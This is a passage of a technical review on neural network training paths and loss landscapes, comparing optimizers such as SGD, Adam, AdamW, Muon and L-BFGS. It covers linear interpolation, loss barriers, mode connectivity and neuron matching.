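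The training paths differed most by architecture, and next by optimizer and batch size together. Among convolutional networks, Adam's paths were more similar to each other than to those of the two SGD variants. For fully connected networks and vision transformers, the choice of optimizer made little difference. Most of the models that strayed from the common region late in training were trained with Adam, and Mao and colleagues speculate that this relates to Adam's higher test error on images.

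Three features of the experiment limit what it shows about optimizers. Mao and colleagues compare paths at equal progress towards the correct labels to remove differences in speed. Their comparison of whole paths includes only networks that reached zero training error, so it leaves out cases where an optimizer failed. In their smaller ImageNet experiment, the ResNets used SGD and the vision transformer used a variant of Adam, so differences between those paths could come from the architecture or the optimizer.

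A follow-up by much of the same group, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the common region comes mainly from the task. It found that linear models trace a region similar to that of deep networks, and that axes computed from linear models alone represent the deep networks well.

Their explanation starts with real images, text and sound, in which a few patterns account for most of the variation. Gradient descent learns each pattern at a rate proportional to its strength. With a step size of 0.5 and strengths of 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02, ten steps remove 99.9% of the error in the first pattern and 9% in the fifth, so the predictions move in few directions. The scale of the starting weights and the number of steps also matter. The theory covers gradient descent and SGD, so it does not explain why Adam's paths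 differ from those of other optimizers in convolutional networks.

PCA can still produce artefacts when applied to a model's predictions. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) runs one PCA over the outputs of several models and warns that turning points in such plots can come from Lissajous curves, an artefact of PCA. It treats the trend in its own plot as meaningful only because a separate measurement, the loss on data unlike the training data, agrees with it.

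Optimizers can also follow different paths within the same plane. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve exactly, starting from zero weights. After centring, the raw output scores of gradient descent, Adam and Muon stay in the same two-dimensional plane, so a two-dimensional plot shows them completely. Within that plane, Adam and Muon each move in a straight line, generally at different angles, and gradient descent follows a different path.

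## What does the straight line from start to finish show?

A plot of the training path depends on the axes its author picks. The straight line from the initial weights θ₀ to the final weights θ_T avoids that choice. It is also cheap to draw, since about 50 points are usually enough. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, used this line to ask whether training has to get past obstacles. They evaluated

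f(α) = L((1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_T)

for α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its initial and final value. The two ends of the curve are real networks with their true losses, but training almost certainly never visited the networks in between.

An ordinary loss curve cannot show the shape of the loss surface. If the curve jumps up and down, the surface may be bumpy, or minibatch noise may be changing the optimizer's direction. If it stays level, the weights may be stuck, or they may be moving around the edge of an obstacle.

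### A smooth descent

Goodfellow and colleagues tested seven models that performed well at the time, including classifiers for MNIST (images of handwritten digits), a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a recurrent language model. On nearly all of them, the loss fell smoothly along the line in a roughly convex curve. For one MNIST network, they also sampled the first and last 1% of the line at 200 points each and found no hidden bumps. They concluded that SGD succeeds because "these tasks are relatively easy to optimize".

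There were two exceptions. The convolutional network had a low, wide barrier near its starting point. A generative model called an MP-DBM had a second minimum with high error partway along the line, and SGD had passed around it.

SGD does not follow the straight line, so a smooth loss along the line does not mean that SGD's path was smooth. For one MNIST network, a low but very steep wall kept SGD in a narrow canyon, away from the easy descent along the line. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that they had studied only successful networks, so tuning might already have selected the problems that are easy for SGD.

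### Modern networks stay near chance

Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the experiment on an MNIST network, on VGG-16 and ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, and on ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The MNIST network behaved as before. On the others, the test loss stayed close to its initial value for most of the line, and the networks classified no better than chance until near the end. For ResNet-50, the loss did not fall until the last of the 100 sampled points.

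Depth alone can produce such a plateau. Goodfellow and colleagues used a model with two weights, y = w₁w₂x, whose loss is (1 − w₁w₂)² when the target output for x = 1 is 1. The table compares this model with one that multiplies ten weights, where every weight in both models starts at 0.1 and ends at 1.

| Position on the line (α) | Loss with two weights | Loss with ten weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
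| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains why the error also stays at chance. If the starting weights are small, then at a fraction α of the way along the line, the signal through r layers grows like αʳ, while the bias (a constant that the last layer adds to each class's score) grows like α. Halfway along the line, the signal in a ten-layer network is at about 0.1% of its final strength and the biases are at 50%, so the network assigns every image to the class with the largest bias. When Wang and colleagues trained networks without biases, the error plateau shrank or disappeared, but the loss plateau remained.

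They also constructed two functions showing that the shape of the loss along the line need not reflect how hard a function is to minimise. Minimising the first is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, yet the loss along the line to its minimum is convex and falls all the way. The second is easy to minimise, but the loss along its line does not fall steadily.

Lines that start later in training can cross loss barriers that don't appear on a line from the initial weights. Frankle drew lines from intermediate checkpoints to the final weights and found barriers when the starting checkpoint was between about steps 16 and 8,000 for VGG-16, 16 and 2,000 for ResNet-20, and 256 and 50,000 for ResNet-50. Training lasted 62,560 steps for the first two networks and 112,590 for ResNet-50. The loss of an untrained network is so high that a line starting there can descend past features that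 would be barriers on a line starting at a lower loss.

### Adam and SGD compared

Those experiments used SGD. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021) compared it directly with adaptive methods in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*. They call a line monotonic if the training loss never rises along it. When a line isn't monotonic, they measure the largest rise from any point to a later one. For example, if the loss along a line runs 2.3, 1.5, 1.9, 0.1, the largest rise is 0.4. They used 50 steps per line and recomputed the batch-normalisation averages at every step, which avoids the outdated averages that distort some slices.

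In experiments with several convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.3, the loss along the line was non-monotonic 3.2 times as often for Adam as for SGD. The average bump in the loss was 0.626 for Adam and 0.016 for SGD. Adam's average is about a quarter of 2.30, the loss of a ten-class classifier that guesses at random.

They also trained fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The table gives the share of lines that were not monotonic, with the number of runs in brackets. It counts only runs that reached a training loss below 0.1.

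| Learning rate | SGD, batch norm | Adam, batch norm | SGD, no batch norm | Adam, no batch norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% (20) | 17% (24) | 0% (4) | 0% (24) |
| 0.003 | 0% (24) | 68% (22) | 0% (8) | 20% (20) |
| 0.01 | 0% (24) | 83% (24) | 0% (12) | 0% (12) |
| 0.03 | 0% (24) | 100% (24) | 0% (20) | 0% (4) |
| 0.1 | 0% (24) | 100% (16) | 20% (20) | no successful runs |
| 0.3 | 17% (24) | 100% (16) | 0% (12) | no successful runs |
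| 1.0 | 83% (24) | 100% (4) | 0% (4) | no successful runs |
| 3.0 | 100% (16) | no successful runs | 0% (4) | no successful runs |

With batch normalisation, the share of failures rises with the learning rate for both optimizers, reaching 83% at 0.01 for Adam and at 1.0 for SGD. Without batch normalisation, failures are rare with either optimizer. RMSprop and K-FAC, which rescales gradients using an estimate of curvature, behaved much like Adam.

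Bump size was less consistent. Among batch-normalised ResNets on CIFAR-10 with non-monotonic lines, the average bump was larger for SGD (0.794) than for Adam (0.351). On CIFAR-100 the order reversed, with 0.055 for SGD and 0.487 for Adam.

### Why equal learning rates are not comparable

As in the two-variable valley earlier, the same learning rate gives the two optimizers steps of very different lengths, so comparing them across a row of the table can make Adam look far more prone to bumps. Suppose a weight has a steady gradient of 0.001. SGD with the momentum of 0.9 that Lucas and colleagues used builds up to steps of 0.01η, so at a learning rate of 1.0 it moves the weight by 0.01 per step. Adam's steps are about η long, so it moves the weight by about the same amount at a learning rate of 0.01. These are the two rates at which 83% of the lines failed.

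Researchers who tune both optimizers therefore search different ranges of learning rates. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) tries 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for SGD, and 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 for Adam. At the middle values of those ranges, the difference that Lucas and colleagues found mostly disappears for ResNets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 combined, the batch-normalised ResNets had non-monotonic lines in 4 of 17 runs for SGD at 0.1 and 3 of 17 for Adam at 0.001. For Adam at 0.1, all 6 runs had them. A gap remains at the middle values for the fully connected networks in the table, where 0% of SGD runs and 17% of Adam runs had non-monotonic lines.

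The 3.2-fold difference comes from pooled runs that used the same range of learning rates for Adam and SGD, so it partly reflects how much of that range was high for Adam and low for SGD.

The mismatch in step length can also be large enough to ruin a comparison of accuracy. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) adapted CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to new tasks using a few labelled images per class. On three datasets, Adam's first step was 82, 126 and 213 times as long as SGD's. Across six datasets, Adam averaged 14.5% accuracy and SGD 74.9%. Scaling Adam's learning rate so that its first step matched SGD's raised Adam's accuracy to 76.0%.

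### The length of the steps, not their direction

Lucas and colleagues tested which part of Adam's update causes the bumps. They trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, without batch normalisation. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.03, the weights ended 14 units from where they started, and the loss along the line was monotonic. When they switched to Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 after 2, 10 or 50 passes through the data, the weights ended between 304 and 346 units away, and the loss was not monotonic along any of the lines.

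They then used grafting, a technique from *Disentangling Adaptive Gradient Methods from Learning Rates* (Agarwal, Anil and colleagues, 2020). At each step, grafting computes the updates two optimizers would make, then combines the length of one with the direction of the other. With SGD's length and Adam's direction, the weights moved less than 17 units and every line was monotonic. With Adam's length and SGD's direction, they moved about 382 units and none of the lines were monotonic.

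Step length can also dominate other comparisons of optimizers. Agarwal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with every pairing of step length and direction from SGD, Adam and AdaGrad. Accuracy was 65.0% to 65.3% with AdaGrad's step lengths and 72.8% to 75.4% with SGD's, whichever optimizer supplied the direction. They conclude that an optimizer's implicit step-size schedule is the main influence on its training curve.

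The grafting test of monotonicity is clean, but it used one small network. Its result is also somewhat at odds with the table above, where none of the 24 Adam runs at 0.001 without batch normalisation had a bump, although the networks were very similar.

### How far the outputs bend

Lucas and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why distance matters. As α goes from 0 to 1, the network's output for one training example traces a curve. Suppose the loss is the squared distance from the correct answer, and the curve ends at that answer. They prove that the loss then falls all the way along the line if the curve's direction turns by less than 90 degrees in total.

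To prove this, suppose the loss rises. The curve then passes through a point A and later a point B that is farther from the correct answer T. In triangle ABT, BT is longer than AT, so the angle at B is less than 90 degrees. Going from A to B and then to T therefore requires a turn of more than 90 degrees.

In the switching experiment, the outputs turned by an average total of 31 to 65 degrees with SGD at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.03, and by about 409 degrees with Adam at 0.001. In general, the farther the weights moved, the more the outputs turned.

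The converse of the theorem does not hold. An output can spiral in towards the right answer, turning many times while the loss keeps falling. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, the outputs turned by 167 degrees and the loss along the lines was still monotonic. The theorem also covers only a single example, whereas the plotted loss is an average over a dataset.

Some bumps have a simpler cause. If minibatch noise leaves the final weights slightly past the bottom of a valley, the line crosses the bottom and climbs a little before it ends, even though there is no obstacle in the way. For example, if the loss is ½x², it falls to zero and then rises to 0.005 along the line from x = 1 to x = −0.1. Bumps as large as Adam's average on CIFAR probably need another explanation.

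### The line does not show the route

The shape of the line depends on where the final weights lie relative to typical starting points, not on the route between them, so a bump on the line does not mean that the optimizer climbed over one. Lucas and colleagues drew lines to the same final weights from 15 random starting points unrelated to the training run. These lines matched the original in whether they were monotonic or had a bump. The researchers then took a ResNet-20 solution whose line had a bump and changed how they sampled the random starting points, setting part of each residual block to zero. The lines to the same solution became monotonic.

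The reverse also happens. In some SGD runs on small datasets, the loss rose sharply during training but fell smoothly along the straight line from start to finish.

The Adam result therefore supports only the claim that, at learning rates that are high for its type of update, Adam takes small image classifiers far from their starting weights, and the loss often rises somewhere along the straight line to their final weights. It is not evidence that Adam meets more obstacles than SGD, or that the difference would remain if both took steps of similar length. It is also weak evidence about language models. Lucas and colleagues tested one, a RoBERTa model trained on Esperanto for a single pass through the data, and the loss fell monotonically along its lines. The next section covers lines between two trained networks.

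### Barriers, distance and accuracy

Researchers have used a monotonic line as a rough measure of how well-behaved a loss landscape is, according to *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024). Lucas and colleagues had already found evidence that a monotonic line doesn't indicate an easy task, since their SGD lines stayed monotonic even when they replaced every training label with a random one. They also found no clear link with accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the VGG networks whose lines had bumps averaged 75.8% test accuracy, and those without averaged 77.0%.

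Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, tested the idea more widely by changing one part of the training setup at a time. Their base network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum, reached 92.2% test accuracy. The loss along its line had a long plateau followed by a sudden drop.

| Change | Loss along the line | Test accuracy |
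|---|---|---|
| Pre-train on ImageNet | Falls steadily | Higher |
| Use less training data | Falls steadily | Lower |
| Cut weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 | Falls steadily | Lower |
| Raise weight decay above 0.0005 | Plateau | Lower |
| Remove weight decay | Barrier in some runs, steady fall in others | Lower |

A steady fall in loss along the line goes with higher accuracy in one row and lower accuracy in two others. Barriers can even accompany higher test accuracy. When Vlaar and Frankle lowered the initial learning rate for only the blocks of layers that had barriers, the barriers vanished, but test accuracy dropped from 92.2% to 90.1%.

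They also tested the link between distance and bumps by training at three fixed learning rates. At 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the weights moved by 1.03, 0.88 and 0.22 times their initial length. If distance caused bumps, the highest rate should have produced them, but only the middle rate gave a non-monotonic line. That network had the best test accuracy of the three.

The ResNet-18 results do not overturn the comparison of Adam and SGD. Those experiments used only SGD, and their distances differ by less than a factor of five, whereas switching to Adam increased the distance more than twentyfold. Vlaar and Frankle also plotted the test loss, which can rise near the end of a line because a network becomes overconfident in its wrong answers. A greater distance may make a bump more likely without determining whether one appears.

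A high point on the line can be a good place to begin training. Vlaar and Frankle took networks trained without weight decay whose lines had barriers, and started new training runs from the weights at the top of the barrier. The new runs trained faster and reached 91.1% test accuracy, against 90.0% from a random start. Starting slightly before or after the peak worked about as well.

### Lines from a pretrained model

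In fine-tuning, the line starts from a trained model, so both ends are useful networks. Mrabah and colleagues measured the loss along lines from the original CLIP to versions fine-tuned with SGD on one image per class. On two datasets, the loss over the full training set was lowest 85% to 87% of the way along. On a third, of textures, it was lowest at 76%, because going further improved the fit to the few labelled images but worsened the fit to the rest of the training set.

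*PEFT-Arena* (2026) found a similar overshoot. Moving partway back along the line restored some of a model's general ability while keeping much of its gain on the new task. Checkpoints saved during training traced a differently shaped curve, and *PEFT-Arena* concludes that stopping early would not reach the best balance available on the line.

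## Do different optimizers end in different regions?

The line from start to finish joins an untrained network to a trained one. To find out whether two optimizers ended in different regions, researchers draw the line between their two finished networks and look for a barrier. *BUMP* (2026) defines its height, for two networks with similar losses, as

barrier = max L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

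where θ_A and θ_B are the two sets of trained weights and the maximum is over α from 0 to 1. If the networks have losses of 0.1 and 0.3, and the loss between them peaks at 2.2, the barrier is 2.0. Researchers call two networks linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero ("mode" is another word for a minimum).

### Five optimizers from one starting point

Im, Tao and Branson (2016), in *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, compared SGD, SGD with momentum, RMSprop, Adadelta (a relative of RMSprop that scales its steps by the size of past updates) and Adam. They trained two convolutional classifiers, NIN and VGG, on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, and a small fully connected network on MNIST for 100. Every optimizer started from the same weights and used the same minibatches, in the same order, and the same dropout masks, which switch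 off random units at each step. Only the update rule and its learning rate differed.

On all three networks, and for each pair of optimizers, a plot of the loss on the plane through the starting weights and the two final points showed a region of high loss between the final points. Surfaces spanning three or four final points showed the same. SGD had the lowest training accuracy and the adaptive methods the highest, but accuracy on new images did not differ between optimizers.

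Two networks can look far apart in parameter space and still compute the same function, so Im and colleagues also compared predictions. Each pair of VGG networks disagreed on about 8% of the test labels. Each network had an error of about 11%, so a pair could have disagreed on at most about 22%, and Im and colleagues concluded that the networks were truly different. The networks also overlapped: if two networks are each wrong on 11% of images and disagree on only 8%, both must be wrong on at least 7%, so most of their mistakes were on the same images.

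### Switching optimizers late in training

Im and colleagues then switched optimizers after 50, 100 or 150 of the 200 passes. Every switched run ended at a different low point in the plot from the run that had not switched. Within a few passes of the switch, the training accuracy jumped to the level typical of the new optimizer.

The distance from the starting weights also moved to the new optimizer's characteristic value. When NIN's training switched from Adam to SGD, the weights moved back towards the start. The starting weights were so small that this distance was almost the same as the length of the weight vector, and Im and colleagues suggest that each optimizer may have a characteristic weight length.

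That would be a less interesting difference than ending in different regions. With batch normalisation, a filter's length does not affect the predictions and plain SGD steps only increase it, so the shrinking after the switch probably came from weight decay. The characteristic length may then depend mostly on the balance between step size and weight decay.

Im and colleagues instead suggest that the surface has many saddles, even late in training, and that each optimizer leaves them in its own characteristic directions. Their evidence is that runs of the same optimizer from different starting points gave very similar loss curves, while the curves differed between optimizers. The similarity between runs largely disappeared without batch normalisation. That fits the weight-length explanation at least as well, because batch normalisation lets the length of the weights vary freely.

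### Adam's wider basins

Im and colleagues compared basin widths by extending the line from the starting weights through the final ones and measuring how far the loss stayed low. Adam's basin was wider than SGD's for NIN and VGG, both as a fraction of the line and in absolute distance, but it was the narrowest for the MNIST network.

Weight length could also produce this result. Halfway along the line, the weights point in the direction θ₀ + θ_T, and with batch normalisation only the direction of each filter matters. If the final weights are perpendicular to the initial ones, the halfway point is 6 degrees from the final direction when the final weights are ten times as long as the initial ones, and 27 degrees when they are twice as long. An optimizer that travels farther will therefore tend to have a wider basin on this plot, and on NIN, Adam's final weights were much farther from the start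 than SGD's.

### Two runs of SGD are separated too

A barrier between Adam and SGD solutions is evidence of an optimizer effect only if there would be no barrier between two runs of the same optimizer. Im and colleagues' own plots show a barrier between SGD runs from different starting points. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) ran a stricter control in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained two copies of one randomly initialised network with the same optimizer and settings, varying only the order of the data and the random changes to the images. They then evaluated 30 points on the line between the trained copies.

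For LeNet on MNIST, trained with Adam, the error rose by less than one percentage point. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, it rose to the level of random guessing, which is 90% on CIFAR-10. A new data order is therefore enough to produce a barrier about as high as it can get, so the barriers between the solutions that Im and colleagues' optimizers reached need no special explanation.

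The 8% disagreement also needs a control. Frankle and colleagues counted disagreements between copies of ResNet-20, pruned to about 17% of the weights and trained with different data orders. Two copies with an error of about 11% disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a change of data order alone can produce more disagreement than the 8% Im and colleagues found between optimizers. For unpruned networks, Frankle and colleagues found no relationship between the number of disagreements and the height of the barrier.

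They also trained a single network for a while before making the copies. The barrier then disappeared surprisingly early:

| Network | Point after which new data orders no longer cause a barrier |
|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% |

Frankle and colleagues tested whether giving the copies a full-length training run after the split changed the result for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, and it did not. In these two networks, the distance between the copies was more than half the distance a network travels during all of training. Two sets of weights can therefore be far apart without a barrier between them.

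These results make the late switches the strongest part of Im and colleagues' evidence. After three quarters of training, a new data order would probably no longer have caused a barrier, yet a new optimizer still led to a separate low point. But the switch also changed the learning rate, for example from 0.001 for Adam to 0.01 for SGD on NIN. Large steps late in training could also keep runs apart, and Im and colleagues otherwise kept learning rates constant, whereas Frankle and colleagues cut theirs tenfold twice in the CIFAR-10 runs. A useful control would be to continue with Adam after pass 150 using a new data order, but Im and colleagues do not report one.

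### Going around the barrier

A curved route with low loss can connect two networks even when the straight line between them crosses a barrier. Draxler and colleagues and Garipov and colleagues both showed this in 2018 for standard image classifiers trained from different starting points, according to Frankle and colleagues.

A loss with three parameters shows how this can happen:

L(x, y, z) = (x² + y² − 1)²

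The loss is zero wherever x² + y² = 1, for any z. A plot of x and z at y = 0 shows two valleys, at x = −1 and x = 1, with a wall of height 1 between them. They are parts of one valley that follows a circle in x and y, but the plot doesn't show the connection because it fixes y at 0.

In real networks, researchers can look for a low-loss path between two trained networks by adding a third set of weights, θ_C, as a bend and training it so that the loss stays low on the two straight segments. In the example, a bend at x = 0 and y = 1.19 keeps the loss below 0.18 along the whole path. More bends would bring the loss closer to zero.

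Im and colleagues' planes contain three or four chosen points and leave out almost every other direction. The high loss they plotted shows only that the final points are in separate basins within each plane, as they acknowledge. Plots can't show that two optimizers reach regions with no low-loss connection, because that would require ruling out every curved route between them.

### Reordering the neurons

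Some barriers come only from the order in which a network stores its neurons. For example, two networks can both compute ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). In network A, neuron 1 takes x₁ as input and neuron 2 takes x₂, with output weights of 1 and −1. Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order. Halfway between A and B, both neurons receive (x₁ + x₂)/2 and both output weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. The line from A to B therefore crosses a barrier, even though both networks compute the same function.

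The neurons in a layer of 50 can be put in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders without changing the network's function. Git Re-Basin, a method by Ainsworth and colleagues, searches for the order of one network's neurons that best matches the other's before drawing the line. *BUMP* reports that Ainsworth and colleagues found pairs of networks with no barrier after this step.

Im and colleagues considered reordering, and the 8% disagreement they found shows that the two networks are not exact rearrangements of each other. Mismatched neurons could still cause most of the barrier, though. Two networks can make somewhat different predictions and still have no barrier between them once their neurons are matched, just as Frankle and colleagues' late copies disagreed on some images without a barrier. To test this for Adam and SGD, someone would have to match the neurons first and then plot the loss along the line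 between the networks.

### A low-loss path from AdamW to Muon

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, ran such a test on GPT-2 models trained with AdamW and Muon. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimizer and dataset, and trained each model for 15,000 steps, or about 983 million tokens. They then reordered the attention heads and neurons of one model to match the other, rotated its internal vectors, and trained a bend point between the two models.

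On five text datasets, straight lines between matched models trained with the same optimizer had barriers of 0.26 to 0.45 for AdamW and 0.18 to 0.43 for Muon. Matching alone therefore did not remove the barrier here, even between models that shared an optimizer. Adding a bend to the path lowered the barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06.

They then joined an AdamW model to a Muon model by a path, using a larger network trained on the One Billion Word dataset. The table shows the validation loss along the path. The last column gives the stable rank of one weight matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. A matrix with a single dominant direction has a stable rank near 1, and one with 100 equally strong directions has a stable rank of 100.

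| Position on the path | Loss | Rise above a straight line between the end losses | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (AdamW) | 3.51 | 0 | 60.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.53 | 0.02 | 61.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.55 | 0.05 | 77.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.53 | 0.04 | 100.3 |
| 0.7 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 108.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.52 | 0.04 | 123.3 |
| 1 (Muon) | 3.48 | 0 | 139.9 |

The largest rise, 0.06, equals the average barrier between two AdamW models or two Muon models on this dataset, although those models were smaller. Changing the optimizer did not add a noticeable barrier. The two ends of the path are still different kinds of solution. Muon's matrix spreads its strength over more than twice as many directions as the other, and the stable rank rises steadily along the path.

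The search for the bend point is itself a long training run, which weakens the test. On One Billion Word, the search made one pass through the dataset, about as much data as the original training used. The result shows that a low-loss route exists, but not that it is easy to find or that an optimizer would follow it. The table also covers only one pair of models.

### A case where no path exists

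Zhang and colleagues also studied the question mathematically, starting from the effect of weight decay. At each step, AdamW moves a weight by at most about the learning rate η and shrinks it by ηλ times its value, so growth stops once the weight reaches about 1/λ. AdamW therefore limits the largest entry of each weight matrix to about 1/λ, while Muon limits the largest singular value to about 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a 100 × 100 matrix with 10 in every entry is within AdamW's limit, but its largest singular value is 1,000, a hundred times Muon's limit.

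For networks with one hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues prove that the zero-loss solutions within one optimizer's limit form a single connected region if the layer is wide enough. Whether AdamW's region touches Muon's depends on the data and the weight decay. Stronger weight decay shrinks the regions and can separate them. When they are separate, wide networks still have a zero-loss path between them, but the path has to go outside the optimizers' limits.

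In a narrow network, there may be no route at all. Zhang and colleagues constructed a dataset in which each input a comes with its opposite −a, and the correct answer is always 1. Their network has two hidden neurons, each of which can be active on a or on −a but not on both, so the neurons have to divide every pair between them. They built the data so that the limits of AdamW and Muon favour different divisions.

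To move from one division to the other, a neuron must switch sides on some pair. When it switches, it is inactive on both a and −a. The other neuron can be active on only one of them, so the network outputs 0 on the other input, where the correct output is 1. The squared loss there is ½(0 − 1)² = ½, so every path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution must reach a loss of at least ½.

The construction proves that two optimizers can favour solutions that no zero-loss path connects, but it depends on finely chosen settings. With 32 examples of 16 numbers each, the paper's formulas put AdamW's weight decay between about 0.97 and 1, whereas the best value in the GPT-2 experiments was typically 0.1. The construction gives little evidence of how often this happens in large networks.

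### SGD against L-BFGS

*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* also searched for low-loss paths, but only between solutions from the same optimizer. It compared SGD on minibatches of 64 images with L-BFGS, a memory-saving version of BFGS, run on the whole dataset with a search for the best step length at each step. The four networks, all trained on MNIST images, were a fully connected classifier, LeNet, an autoencoder (which learns to reproduce its input) and an LSTM (a recurrent network). Each optimizer trained each network from 75 random starts, and the analysis kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss.

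The paths were straight lines with ten added sine waves:

θ(t) = tθᵢ + (1 − t)θⱼ + Σ bₙ sin(nπt)

The sine terms are zero at both ends, so the path always joins the two networks. The algorithm adjusted the coefficients bₙ to lower the total loss at 50 points, with a small penalty on long paths. For each set of 48 solutions, it joined 300 random pairs and recorded the highest loss on each path.

The paths between SGD solutions had lower peaks than those between L-BFGS solutions for every network except the autoencoder. The paper concludes that SGD finds smooth, well-connected regions and L-BFGS finds isolated minima. But L-BFGS differs from SGD in two ways, since it uses curvature and has no minibatch noise, and the comparison does not separate their effects. The path-finding algorithm also did not match neurons before joining the networks. Since no path joined an SGD solution to an L-BFGS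 one, the experiment does not show whether the two optimizers end in separate regions.

The two groups of solutions separated clearly in the kernel PCA plots described earlier, but not with ordinary PCA. The paper therefore concluded that the separation was radial, meaning that the L-BFGS weights were farther from the common centre, with no preferred direction. For the LSTM, the typical size of a weight after full training was 0.73 with L-BFGS and 0.32 with SGD.

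The plots also compared fully trained L-BFGS solutions, most of them overfitted, with SGD solutions taken at their lowest test loss. When both groups were taken at their lowest test loss, the separation nearly vanished for the fully connected classifier and LeNet but remained for the other two networks. Much of the apparent difference in region was therefore a difference in weight norm, and some came from training L-BFGS for longer.

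### Which weights carry the curvature?

*Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* compares optimizers by the direction of strongest curvature rather than by their paths. The experiments used a fully connected network with about 90,000 parameters, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with SGD, Adam and SAM. SAM looks for flat minima by updating the weights with the gradient from a nearby point of higher loss. Each optimizer ran from five random starts for 100,000 steps.

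The researchers tracked the leading eigenvector of the Hessian through training. Its direction gradually stabilized with SGD, but with Adam it kept turning until it was almost unrelated to its earlier direction. As a baseline for unrelated directions, they used the leading eigenvectors of different untrained networks, whose cosine similarity on MNIST averaged 0.05 in absolute value.

They also measured how many weights the eigenvector involves by adding up the fourth powers of its entries. An eigenvector spread evenly over k weights gives 1/k. The sum rose to about 0.1 for Adam, as if around ten weights dominated the steepest direction, and fell to about 0.0001 for SGD, as if the direction involved 10,000 weights. These differences held for most batch sizes and learning rates, but not when training used the full dataset at each step.

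The paper infers that the optimizers explore "qualitatively distinct regions" of the landscape. The measurements show a consistent difference, but concentration can change without any change in the network's function. In the two-weight ReLU network from the earlier rescaling example, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same predictions. The leading eigenvector is (0.71, 0.71) at the first point, with a concentration of 0.5, and about (0.01, 1) at the second, with a concentration of almost 1. So Adam's concentrated eigenvectors could partly reflect how its steps balance the weights of different neurons.

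The same study drew straight lines between the best solutions of the three optimizers, extending them beyond both ends. For each optimizer, it chose the most accurate of the five runs, so the solutions on a line could come from different random starts. We can learn little about the optimizers from barriers on these lines, because Im and colleagues also found barriers between SGD runs from different starts. The study has no line between two runs of the same optimizer for comparison.

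### Do the solutions behave differently?

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the field judges optimizers too much by speed. On a convex loss, such as a bowl, every optimizer that converges reaches the same lowest loss, so speed is what matters. A neural network's loss has many minima, and they argue that the optimizer influences which one training reaches and what properties the solution has. They want researchers to design optimizers that lead to solutions with particular properties, as researchers already do with architectures.

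Their main example is forgetting. They trained small networks with SGD, AdamW or Shampoo on three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with its pixels shuffled differently. Shampoo rescales gradients with full matrices, so it can account for how changing one weight affects the gradient of another. The three optimizers started from identical weights, and each had its own tuned settings. They stopped training on each version when its test error was lowest.

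Averaged over ten seeds, Shampoo had the best final accuracy on all three versions, which Pascanu and colleagues attribute to less forgetting. Its network's activations also varied along fewer directions. In a second test, a network learned the digits two at a time. With Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair by the end, while with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not eliminate this difference.

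The other example is an optimizer that multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's own size, |w|^β. With β = 1 and equal gradients, a weight of 0.01 moves one hundredth as far as a weight of 1. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, and a user can delete many of them after training with little loss of accuracy. But training becomes slower and harder to tune. The optimizer adapts Powerpropagation, an existing method that gets the same effect by changing how the network represents its weights.

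This evidence shows more directly than barriers do whether solutions differ, because it compares what the trained networks can do. But Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method, and the forgetting tests used only small networks on MNIST. Shampoo's advantage also does not show that Adam and SGD differ in the same way.

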